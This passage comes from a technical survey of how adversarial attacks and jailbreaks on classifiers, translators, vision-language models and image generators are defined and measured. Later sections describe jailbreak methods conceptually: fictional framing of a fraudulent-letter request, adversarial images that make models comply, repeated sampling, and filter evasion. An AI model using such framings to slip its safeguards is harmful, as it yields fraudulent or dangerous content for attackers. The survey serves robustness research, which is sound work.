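A certificate in one norm carries over to another, though the resulting guarantee is often much weaker. With n features, a Euclidean radius of r guarantees a radius of at least r/√n in the maximum norm. For the two-feature filter, this gives 0.28/√2 ≈ 0.198, very close to the true 0.2. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it divides the radius by about 55.

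A mail service receives only the altered message x′, not the original x. A certificate for x′ is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the filter certifies x′ to a radius of 0.28, any original within that distance would have received the same label, so altering it did not change the filter's decision.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The main public record of attack results is RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers. It tests most models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a more effective attack. In the maximum-norm test on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The leading model has an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data.

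In the game, the attacker beats the leading model 26.29% of the time. The model misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered pictures, so if that error rate is the baseline, the attacker's advantage is about 0.20. Against the ordinary classifier, the advantage is about 0.95.

Progress on this test has slowed. The best-known early defence, from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. A model from October 2020 reached 65.87%, one from 2023 reached 71.07%, and the current leader dates from 2024. Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, included 98 models in this test, none from after 2024. The slowdown may be due as much to researchers working on other problems as to any technical limit. Work on certificates has continued, and the certified results below come from Hu and colleagues' 2026 paper.

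| Pictures | Result | Limit on the change | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Leading model, under attack | 8/255, maximum norm | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | 36/255, Euclidean norm | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Leading model, under attack | 8/255, maximum norm | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Certified | 36/255, Euclidean norm | 63.6% | 55.2% |
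| ImageNet | Average of 30 models, under attack | 4/255, maximum norm | 73.12% | 46.69% |
| ImageNet | Certified | 36/255, Euclidean norm | 57.0% | 41.2% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories of small pictures, and ImageNet has a thousand categories of larger ones. The leading figures for CIFAR-100 also come from RobustBench. The certified figures on the two CIFAR collections look better than the attack figures only because the permitted change is much smaller. A Euclidean change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each number by about two-thirds of a brightness step, compared with eight steps in the maximum-norm test. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 55.8% at a Euclidean distance of 108/255. A separate ImageNet model trained for a distance of 1 has a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

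Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit, because an attack may miss a bad input that exists. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the worst change exactly is computationally intractable in general, and that later attacks showed 18 published defences to be weaker than their developers had reported. The leaderboard has had similar corrections. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Another model dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. Bunzel still gives the higher figure for MeanSparse and calls it the most robust model.

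Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit, so the true value lies between them when both come from the same test. RobustBench includes a small network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The leading model scores 73.71% under attack but has no certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy could be lower.

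Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found an average drop of 7.6 percentage points in the maximum-norm test on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a related design because no figure for the exact one was available. For exact matches on CIFAR-100, the average drop was 14 points.

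The leading robust model makes almost 13 times as many mistakes on unattacked CIFAR-10 images as the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of them right. For a mail service that rarely faces skilled attackers, a similar increase in misfiled mail could do more harm than the attacks.

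## Applying the definition to generative models

If a spam filter gives different labels to two versions of a message that deserve the same label, at least one of the labels is wrong. A translation model samples its words and can translate a sentence well in several ways, so a changed output is much weaker evidence of failure.

Some recent definitions don't account for this. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) counts an untargeted attack on a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and replies in text, as successful if the reply differs at all from the one for the unaltered image. Under this rule, an attack succeeds if it changes "a dog on the grass" to "a dog on a lawn". If the model samples its replies, submitting the unaltered image again would often count as a successful attack.

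Treating every possible text as a separate label doesn't help either. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that the number of labels would be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 20 tokens per text, that is about 10⁹⁴ labels, nearly all of which would differ from some other label only in wording.

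The acceptance predicate φ avoids this problem because it can return 1 for every faithful translation. But someone has to apply it to each output, and researchers have mostly used criteria that are easier to measure. They check whether a chosen output appears, check whether the output gets worse by more than the input changed, or estimate how likely a bad output is.

### A chosen target

When Kos, Fischer and Song wrote *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017), they knew of no earlier work that used adversarial inputs against generative models. They attacked autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from it. In their scenario, two people share such a network and send each other only the numbers, to save bandwidth. An attacker with a copy of the network puts a picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender compresses the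 picture and sends it, but the receiver's network rebuilds something else, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

Let G be the network, x an ordinary picture and y the kind of output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that solves

minimize L(x, x′), subject to ORACLE(G(x′)) = y

where L is a distance and ORACLE sorts outputs into classes. The oracle deals with the variety of outputs, because any picture that reads as a request for money will do. For the translator, y could be the class of all translations in which the tenant has to pay.

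In the experiments, a trained classifier served as the oracle, but it was easier to fool than the autoencoder. One attack on handwritten digits reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and made it assign the attacker's target label every time, even though many of the rebuilt images didn't show that digit. Kos and colleagues therefore ran each rebuilt image through the autoencoder again before classifying it, which improved the classifier's accuracy by 60% on average. They also reported two success rates, one for images rebuilt as any wrong digit and one for images rebuilt as the target. These rates could differ a lot, as when this attack aimed for a 4 and mostly produced images that looked like a 5.

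An attack can produce its target output without the model making a mistake. On photographs of house numbers, 11 of 12 altered images produced the target digit, zero. But two of the 12 altered images already looked like zeros, and two more could be read either way. In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) found a clearer case in a published attack on an English-to-German translator. The attack was meant to produce the words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"). It did so by changing a sentence about a toddler cooking into one about a dog sitting, which the translator translated correctly.

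According to *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024), this problem is common. These attacks try to make a chosen word appear in the translation or disappear from it, and testers compare the result with a translation of the original sentence. Many of the resulting examples are invalid because the attacker can change that same word in the source sentence. The simplest fix is to require both that the target appears and that φ rejects the output. Replacing "landlord" with "tenant" in a contract notice then doesn't count as a successful attack if the system translates "tenant" correctly.

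One advantage of using a target is that a long, specific text will almost never appear by chance if the attacker changes nothing, even when the model samples. Kos and colleagues turned sampling off for their main results, but in a separate check, turning it on made little visible difference to most images. A single target word is more likely to appear without an attack, because the translator may sometimes choose it anyway.

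### Damage relative to the change

Many attackers have no particular output in mind and just want a bad one. Henderson and colleagues proposed a measure for this that was meant to cover generation and classification together. They took the idea from control theory, where a stable system responds to a small change in its input with a proportionally small change in its output:

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′)

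Here D_out is a distance between outputs and D_in is a distance between inputs. For text, the distance was computed from the angle between two sentence vectors produced by a program called InferSent. The attacker may rewrite the whole message, but a large change in the output is then expected.

The measure needs no reference translation because it compares the translator's outputs with each other. However, it can't be used to distinguish changes that make a translation worse from changes that make it better. If the translator gets the original notice wrong and the altered one right, the gain may be high.

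A high gain is not necessarily a mistake, so Henderson and colleagues compared the gain from attacks with the gain between randomly paired ordinary texts. For a program that summarizes news, the average gain was about 2.2 for ordinary texts and 135 for attacks.

That second average depends heavily on cases where the input change is close to zero. In one of the researchers' examples, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a description of a government. InferSent put the distance between the two sentences at 0.00, while the summaries differed by 0.46, and the gain was 4,693.82. The gain was finite only because the researchers had added a small constant to the denominator, apparently 0.0001. With a constant of 0.01, it would have been about 47. The replacement also changes the sentence's meaning, so the huge gain reflects InferSent's failure to detect that change more than it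 reflects the summarizer's behavior.

Using the number of changed words as the input distance keeps the gain from exploding, because any altered sentence has at least one changed word, but it doesn't measure how much the meaning changed. For attacks on a film review classifier, the average gain per changed word was 0.241, with a confidence interval from 0.227 to 0.255. With InferSent as the input distance, the average was 22.6 and the interval ran from −3.96 to 42.5, although a gain can't be negative.

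Sampling makes the problem worse. Suppose two sampled translations of the same message differ by 0.1 on average. As the attacker's change to the message shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, the gain from sampling alone rises from 1 to 100. Every translator that samples would therefore look extremely unstable when the attacker changes almost nothing.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used addition instead of division. In their view, an attack on a translator should preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the translation. They first score how similar the altered message is to the original, from 0 to 1. Then they score the translations of both messages against a human reference translation, and compute

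relative loss = (score before − score after) / score before

or 0 if the score didn't fall. The attack succeeds if

input similarity + relative loss > 1

Suppose the translation of a contract notice scores 0.60 before the attack and 0.36 after it. The relative loss is 0.24/0.60 = 0.4. If the altered notice has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the two add up to 1.2 and the attack succeeds. If the similarity is 0.5, they add up to 0.9 and the attack fails, because the notice lost more of its meaning (0.5) than the translation did (0.4).

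The two measures are closely related. The sum exceeds 1 exactly when the relative loss exceeds 1 minus the similarity, which is the same as a gain above 1 if those are the two distances. They differ in how they rank successful attacks:

| Input similarity | Relative loss | Sum | Success? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Yes | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.01 | Yes | 2 |
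| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 1.0199 | Yes | 200 |

The sum can never exceed 2, so it stays bounded as the input change approaches zero. But the loss required for a successful attack also approaches zero. At a similarity of 0.9999, any loss above 0.0001 counts, and a translator that samples can easily lose 2% by picking a different synonym. A tester would have to translate both messages many times and compare the average scores. Michel and colleagues mention that the threshold also needs adjusting for classifiers. When a label changes from right to wrong, the relative loss is 1, so any similarity above zero would be enough.

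They tried three attacks on models that translate French, German and Czech into English, each of which replaced three words. For one French model, unrestricted replacement caused a relative loss in translation quality of 0.256, but the altered input's similarity to the original was only 0.743, for a sum of 0.999. Swapping letters inside words, which people can usually still read, caused a slightly smaller loss of 0.236 but kept the similarity at 0.866, for a sum of 1.102. A test that measured only the damage to the translations would have ranked the unrestricted attack first for this model. Across the models, letter-swapping was the only attack whose sum consistently averaged above 1.

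These figures depend on chrF, a score for how many short runs of characters two texts share. Its correlation with human ratings of similarity was only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, though this was better than the two alternatives tested. A missing "not" barely changes a score of this kind. Suppose the attacker deletes the word from "the tenant is not liable", and the translator correctly leaves it out too. With a similarity of 0.9 and a loss of 0.15 against the old reference, the sum is 1.05, so the attack counts as a success even though the translation is correct. The framework also allows human ratings, which would avoid this problem but are slow and expensive.

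The reference is also a practical difficulty, since a mail service has no human translations of its incoming mail. Researchers have tried translating the output back and comparing it with the original, but a poor match may come from errors in the return translation. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022) adds a second round trip to keep only examples that expose errors in the translator under attack. Even this can miss failures, because a translator that copied a sentence without translating it might score very well on the trip back.

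### The probability of a bad output

The general security game already allows for sampling, because it runs INFER once on the attacker's input and asks how likely φ is to reject the result. For a single message x, let

p(x) = Pr[φ rejects the translation of x]

where the probability is over the translator's random choices. The effect of replacing x with x′ is p(x′) − p(x). If the translator gets the honest notice wrong 1% of the time and the altered notice wrong 30% of the time, the attacker's advantage on this notice is 0.29.

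This definition seems the best of the three for a translator. φ judges each translation against the message the translator received, so a correct translation of a changed message never counts as a failure. If the attacker changes nothing, the advantage is exactly zero, however much the outputs vary. The definition needs no reference and no distance between outputs, although the threat model may still limit the change to the input. It does need someone who reads both languages and may have to check hundreds of translations.

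A translator that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. If it counted as failing whenever it could produce a bad output, every such translator would fail on every message.

Checking one output is not enough either. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose drawing many samples and computing an upper limit on the probability of a bad one. If none of n samples is bad, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.3% for 1,024 samples, 3% for 100 and 95% for one. A single good translation is therefore almost no evidence that bad ones are rare. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes the same point about harmful text. It estimates the probability of such text from a limited tree of the most likely continuations, because summing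 the probabilities of all continuations is intractable.

Many tests always take the most likely next token instead of sampling, which can hide failures that users will see. Scholten and colleagues tested a model whose developers had tried to make it forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them when it always took the most likely token, but it still gave some correct answers when sampled. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of a leak under sampling was above 10%.

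Errors also differ in severity, so Scholten and colleagues allow a harm score between 0 and 1 for each output. For example, translator A might reverse the meaning of a notice once in a hundred times (harm 1) and otherwise be perfect, while translator B is always slightly clumsy (harm 0.05).

| | Probability of harm above 0.5 | Expected harm | Expected harm + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
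| Translator A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Translator B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

B is worse by expected harm, but A is worse by the other two measures. The last column is a score that Scholten and colleagues suggest using during development because it penalizes rare but serious outputs. The probability of a serious error is probably the right measure for contracts, while expected harm may be enough for newsletters.

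An average can also hide what an attack changed. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that optimizing a prompt mainly made models refuse less often and hardly changed the average harm of the answers they did give.

Graded scores need more samples. With 1,024 samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of exceeding any given level of harm is the share of samples that exceeded it plus 3.8 percentage points. A tester who saw translator A make its serious error in 1% of samples could claim only that the true rate is at most 4.8%.

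Scholten and colleagues measure the outputs for fixed inputs, so their method gives p(x) but doesn't include an attacker who searches for bad inputs. The choice of x matters too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. If the same is true of the translator, a single wording is a poor baseline. An attacker who raises the error rate from 0.1% to 10% has achieved little if some ordinary rewordings also reach 10%. The average of p over several ordinary wordings would be a fairer baseline.

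### Vision-language models and image generators

Recent definitions for vision-language models mostly use a chosen target. The attacker changes an image's pixels within a limit to make the model reply with a preset text. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models* requires an exact match, so an attack fails if the reply has every word right but adds a comma. This rule is probably too strict, while the paper's rule for untargeted attacks is far too loose.

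Other definitions specify which of the user's questions the attack should affect. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) requires one altered image to produce the same preset response whatever the user asks. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) distinguishes attacks that replace the model's description of the whole image from attacks that change the answer to one question without affecting unrelated content. An attack of the second kind succeeds only if the model gives the target answer and the unrelated content stays the same, so a test needs to check both.

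*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks on the open model LLaVA with its original image encoder succeeded almost every time, and that the quality of the captions collapsed. The two results are closely related, since a caption that matches the attacker's target will rarely match the photograph.

Definitions of the other two kinds exist for image generators, which turn a text prompt into a picture. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measures damage by scoring how well the picture matches the description before and after a change to the prompt, but it doesn't divide by the size of the change. Two generators, CogView-3-Plus and Dall-E 3, scored slightly higher after the change, which Michel and colleagues would record as a loss of zero.

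In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a definition based on the whole distribution. A changed prompt is adversarial if it keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the probability distribution over pictures. This is close to the general definition of Schwinn and colleagues, with a distance that is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they aren't. In practice, Zhang and colleagues generate pictures from both prompts and test whether those from the changed prompt match the original prompt less well. This test is narrower than the definition. If a typo in a prompt for a doctor made every doctor in the pictures a man, the distribution would change, but the pictures might still match the original prompt equally well. The changes they test are also random typos, so the result describes careless users better than attackers.

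The newest work on image generators is mostly about unsafe pictures. *TokenProber* (2025) defines a safety filter as robust if it makes the same decision on prompts that produce similar pictures. This is the prediction-change definition for classifiers, with closeness measured on the generator's output instead of the prompt. *DiSCO* (2026) treats the unsafe pictures that get past a system's safeguards as part of the distribution the generator has learned. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) defines an unsafe generation rate as the probability that a judge flags a picture when both the prompt and the picture are drawn at random.

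That rate depends on which prompts the tester includes. Friedrich and colleagues used 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. A generator trained without any images flagged as unsafe produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time, and one whose training data was 9.6% unsafe did so 26.4% of the time. On the safe prompts alone, every generator had a rate of about 1%. The cleaner generator's rate on adversarial prompts must have been about 18%, so its overall rate would have been roughly 10% if the test had used equal numbers of both kinds. Subtracting 1% from 18% doesn't give the attacker's advantage, because the safe and adversarial prompts ask for different things.

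The rate also depends on the judge. When four automatic judges labelled the same 7.94 million training images, one flagged 1.2% as unsafe and another flagged 12.8%.

Seferis and colleagues use a judge to turn generation back into classification, which lets them issue certificates. The judge sorts replies into harmful and harmless, or groups replies that mean the same thing. They then apply randomized smoothing to the image, with the judge's commonest answer as the class. If the judge calls at least 80% of the replies harmless and is wrong 10% of the time, the true share of harmless replies is at least

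(0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.875

The result is higher than 0.8 because random errors pull the observed share towards one half. The paper also proves that if the error rate is unknown but below 50%, the tester can safely use 0.8 itself.

The proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, which may not be true of real judges. Suppose only 40% of the replies are harmless, and the judge labels all of those correctly but misses 30% of the harmful ones. It will then label 58% of the replies harmless, so the certificate would be for the wrong class even though the judge's overall error rate is only 18%.

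## Applying the definition to jailbreaks

Measuring damage to the output can identify a bad translation but not a jailbreak, because a jailbroken assistant may do excellent work, such as writing a fraudulent letter that most bank customers would believe. A definition of a jailbreak therefore has to state what the model should have refused, even though nobody has a formal definition of "harmful".

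### A request, a transformation and a judge

The standard definition has three parts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, start with a harmful request P that a safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to it, and the model responds to the new prompt with R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if

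Judge(R, P) = true

which means that the response does what P asked for. When the user of the email assistant recasts a request for a fraudulent bank letter as a scene in a novel, P is the plain request, T(P) is the request for the scene, and the judge checks whether the response contains a usable letter.

The judge never sees T(P), because the transformation may disguise the original intent. Suppose the assistant writes a scene in which a character posts a fraudulent letter, but the scene omits the letter's text. The scene satisfies T(P), but the attack has failed because the attacker still has no letter. The corrupted-instance definition for classifiers similarly compares the output for an altered input with the correct label of the original.

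Two parts of this definition are too simple. T turns one prompt into another without using the model's replies, but many attackers adjust their prompts after seeing those replies. Five of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues list take several conversational turns. "Normally refuse" is also vague for a model that samples its words. If the assistant refuses the plain request 70% of the time, it's unclear whether the definition applies.

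### The same definition as a game

The acceptance predicate φ takes the prompt, the context and the result, so it has no place for the original request. The simplest solution is a separate predicate for each forbidden request: φ_P returns 0 if the result does what P asks and 1 otherwise. The game then runs as follows:

1. The challenger trains the model and fixes the system prompt s.
2. The challenger picks P from a list of forbidden requests and gives it to the attacker.
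3. The attacker, who may have white-box or black-box access, writes a user message u.
4. The model produces a result from s and u.
5. The attacker wins if φ_P returns 0.

T is now whatever the attacker does in step 3, including testing drafts on the model. In a longer conversation, steps 3 and 4 repeat, with earlier messages added to the context. In practice, a judge replaces φ_P.

A baseline replaces the condition that the model normally refuses P:

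Adv(P) = Pr[φ_P rejects the result for u] − Pr[φ_P rejects the result for P]

If the plain request produces the fraudulent letter 2% of the time and the novel version produces it 45% of the time, the advantage is 0.43. This baseline is narrower than the one Villa and colleagues use, which also covers any jailbreak someone could find without seeing the model.

For a fixed P, φ_P depends only on the result. Requiring a result to pass φ_P for every forbidden P gives a single set of forbidden outputs, like the set D* that Kim and colleagues use. The two versions differ when an attacker asks for a fraudulent letter and gets a racist joke instead, because the joke is in D* but the attacker doesn't win the game for that P.

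### An image that is both an adversarial example and a jailbreak

One input can meet the definitions of both an adversarial example and a jailbreak. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) studied models that take an image and a text request. The models usually refused harmful requests accompanied by an ordinary photograph of a panda, but often complied when the photograph was altered slightly, with no pixel value changed by more than 16/255.

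The altered picture x′ is an adversarial example because it lies within a fixed distance of an ordinary picture x and makes the model err. The input is a jailbreak because the model now does what P asks. Here T changes only the picture, not the words of P.

A single picture worked for a wide range of requests, including kinds the researchers hadn't used when making it. In the game, this attacker chooses x′ before the challenger picks P, which is harder than writing a new message for each request. The finding held for three models, and pictures made for one model also worked to some extent on the others.

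Qi and colleagues also tried pictures with no limit on the change, which were still jailbreaks but no longer fit the classic definition of an adversarial example. Pictures give an attacker far more options than text does. In one of the models, a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens in the input. There are about 10¹²⁸ texts of that length, assuming 10,000 possible words for each token, but about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible pictures.

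### Query and concept

For text, it is harder to specify what the attacker must leave unchanged. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) splits every prompt into a concept c, the information the prompt concerns, and a query q, which tells the model what to do with that information. In a request for a cake recipe, the recipe is the concept and "Tell me how to" belongs to the query. The attacker may change only the query, so T turns (q, c) into (q′, c).

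This works well for the novel, where the fraudulent letter is the concept and the fictional frame is the query. It works less well if the user asks for a sample fraudulent letter to train bank staff, because the training purpose could be a disguise or could make this a different request with different acceptable answers. Su and colleagues count anything that changes the set of possible answers as part of the concept. To apply that rule, a tester must already know which answers each version of the request allows, which is much of what φ was supposed to determine.

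Under this definition, a prompt is a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. At p = 0.01, an attacker who keeps resending the prompt needs at most 100 tries on average to get one harmful answer.

Their attacker also has a limited reach r, the furthest that changing the query can move the model's distribution of answers towards harmful ones. If the plain request gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the threshold is 1%, the attacker has to shift at least 0.9 percentage points of probability. Unlike a pixel limit, which restricts the input, r restricts the attack's effect, so checking whether a prompt is within the limit requires running the model.

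The main theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that such an attacker can find a jailbreak, where the randomness is over the models that training might produce:

1 − C × (1 − Φ(a + r√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, a rises with the share of harmful answers, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. C measures how heavily training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with an even spread over all possible distributions of answers.

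Suppose n = 10,001, r = 0.02 and a = 0, where a = 0 roughly means that the harmful share of possible answers equals the threshold. The expression in the inner brackets is then 2, and 1 − Φ(2) is about 0.023. With C = 1, the attacker succeeds with probability at least 98%. With C = 10, the bound falls to 77%. When C is above about 44, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing.

Su and colleagues call this theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it requires that models not be concentrated in an extremely safe area. Safety training is meant to produce that concentration, and C could be enormous with thousands of possible answers. The theorem also assumes that training makes harmful answers rarer without removing them. This assumption has some support from experiments they cite, which extracted such answers from safety-trained models by changing only how the model selects its words.

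### Behaviour expectation bounds

An earlier theory leaves out the request. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) scores each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good) and studies the model's average score after a prompt. If +1 stands for a result that φ accepts and −1 for one that it rejects, an average of −0.8 means that the model fails 90% of the time.

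They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

M = αM₋ + (1 − α)M₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

new odds of M₋ = old odds × (probability of the prompt under M₋ / its probability under M₊)

Suppose α is 0.001 and every sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After three sentences, the two components have about equal weight. After five, the bad one has 99% of the weight, and the model behaves almost exactly like it.

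The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- **α is above zero.** The bad component has some weight, however small.
- **The components stay distinguishable.** Each further sentence of text from the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average, however long the text already is.
- **The bad component is always bad.** Its average score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.

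For any δ > 0, there is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + δ, and it needs no more than about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4)

sentences. With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about five sentences. If training makes the bad component another billion times rarer, the figure rises only to about nine.

Other precautions lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't rule it out. If the service generates 1,000 responses and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound on prompt length rises by ln(1,000)/β, or 1.4 sentences in this example. A protective system prompt raises the bound roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to overcome the model's refusals, because each refusal is text typical of the good component.

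Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 with traits such as agreeableness. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they used a version tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for M₋. The fitted curve predicted that about three sentences would be enough to elicit bad behaviour, and the model's behaviour did deteriorate at around that length. They also estimated that β was five times as large after safety training as before. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit.

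The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Splitting a model into two components is always possible, but the second and third assumptions may fail for a particular behaviour. The theorem also requires the model's weights to stay fixed and covers only the next sentence of output. It does not apply to a service that steers the model's internal calculations while it runs or blocks bad results afterwards.

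The paper suggests that limiting prompt length might protect a well-aligned model. The bound doesn't support this, because it gives a length sufficient for a jailbreak but doesn't rule out shorter prompts that would also work.

This theory also has no P. A prompt that makes the assistant disagreeable lowers its score, but a disagreeable assistant may still refuse to write the fraudulent letter, or write it badly. The theorem therefore describes a general loss of good behaviour, which may or may not include a jailbreak in the standard sense.

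*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses "fundamental limit" to mean the best result that any training algorithm could achieve with a given base model and a given measure of good behaviour. The 2023 theorem instead concerns what a prompt can undo.

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 theorem predicts how often real attacks succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) fits a model to measured success rates for attackers who try many variations of the same request. Contrary to earlier work, the success rate did not follow a fixed power law as the number of tries grew. With only 400 harmful prompts, the shape of the curve after many tries depended on the hardest prompts. The experiments used mid-sized open models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

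### The Jailbreak Paradox

*Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024) defines a successful jailbreak as any malicious prompt that gets a malicious output from the model. The paper, which is labeled a work in progress, presents two theorems about detecting jailbreaks.

According to the first theorem, some models have no jailbreak classifier with arbitrarily good accuracy. The proof assumes that the most powerful model that can be jailbroken has such a classifier. Making this model decline to answer whenever the classifier detects a jailbreak gives a more powerful model, which is meant to contradict the assumption that the original was the most powerful.

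The proof doesn't work. If the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the combined model. The original was only the most powerful of the models that can be jailbroken, so there is no contradiction. If the classifier makes mistakes, it may block good answers, so the combined model may not be better than the original. The proof also assumes that a most powerful model exists, although there could be an endless series of better ones.

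The second theorem states that if one model is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, the stronger model can detect jailbreaks of the weaker one, but the weaker can never detect all jailbreaks of the stronger. The rule against the word "purple" that Kim and colleagues studied is a counterexample to the second half, because even a very weak model can check any model's output for one word. A weaker model may well miss a jailbreak written in a language it can't read, but that depends on the rule it has to enforce and on whether it sees the output.

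The supporting experiment used three jailbreaks in Tamil on three models, each of which then judged all nine responses. GPT-4o, the strongest, judged all six responses from the other two models correctly, but only one of its own three. Tamil-Llama, a weaker model trained further on Tamil, did just as well as GPT-4o on GPT-4o's responses, also judging one of the three correctly. Nine responses are too few to support a general claim.

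Ball and colleagues later proved results about filters that give much stronger support to the idea that some jailbreaks escape detection. Their result on output filters also casts doubt on the claim that a stronger checker is enough.

They also considered filters that can rewrite a prompt instead of just blocking it, for instance by paraphrasing every message before the assistant reads it. For some models, these filters also fail if there is a way to hide a mark in text that survives the filter's edits.

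### Four hard cases

Definitions of a jailbreak differ on cases that a person might also find hard to judge. The table includes a measure from *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) of how much information leaked to the attacker.

| Case | Standard form | Query and concept | Set of forbidden outputs | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model grants a plain harmful request | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
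| The model repeats harmful text that the user supplied | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| The model gives a harmless answer to a harmful question | No | No | No | Little or none |
| The attacker assembles harmful knowledge from innocuous answers | No | No | No | Yes |

If the assistant writes a fraudulent letter in response to a plain request, this isn't a jailbreak under the standard form, because the model doesn't normally refuse P. Su and colleagues do count it as one. In the game, φ_P rejects the letter, but this failure is already counted in the baseline, so the advantage is zero.

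Their own experiments show how much this matters. They tested three versions of one model on a standard set of harmful requests: one with no training on human preferences, one with the usual kind, and one with a modified kind meant to enlarge the range of safe answers to harmful prompts.

| Preference training | Plain requests | Average of ten attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.25% | 45.70% | 13.45 points |
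| Usual | 27.50% | 43.45% | 15.95 points |
| Modified | 23.50% | 38.30% | 14.80 points |

The modified training gave the safest model by both success rates. The untrained model has the smallest difference, mostly because it grants so many requests without any attack. The least effective attack on that model succeeded only 26.75% of the time, less often than plain requests did. The paper's averages count plain requests as an eleventh attack, which makes the other ten look slightly less effective than they were.

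**Supplied text.** A user might paste in a fraudulent letter and ask the assistant to repeat it. The judge in the standard form receives the plain request for such a letter and a response that contains one, so it records a success. Hiding T(P) keeps disguises from misleading the judge, but it also keeps the judge from knowing that the attacker already had the letter. The split into query and concept gives no clear answer. The pasted letter belongs to the concept because it changes the possible answers, but a request to criticize the same letter would be harmless.

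A judge could see both P and T(P), with instructions to give no credit for anything the attacker supplied. The leakage measure does this automatically, because the attacker learns nothing from their own text. One may still reasonably want the assistant to refuse, for example if it would send the letter to someone else. The failure is then in the action, which a separate clause of φ can cover.

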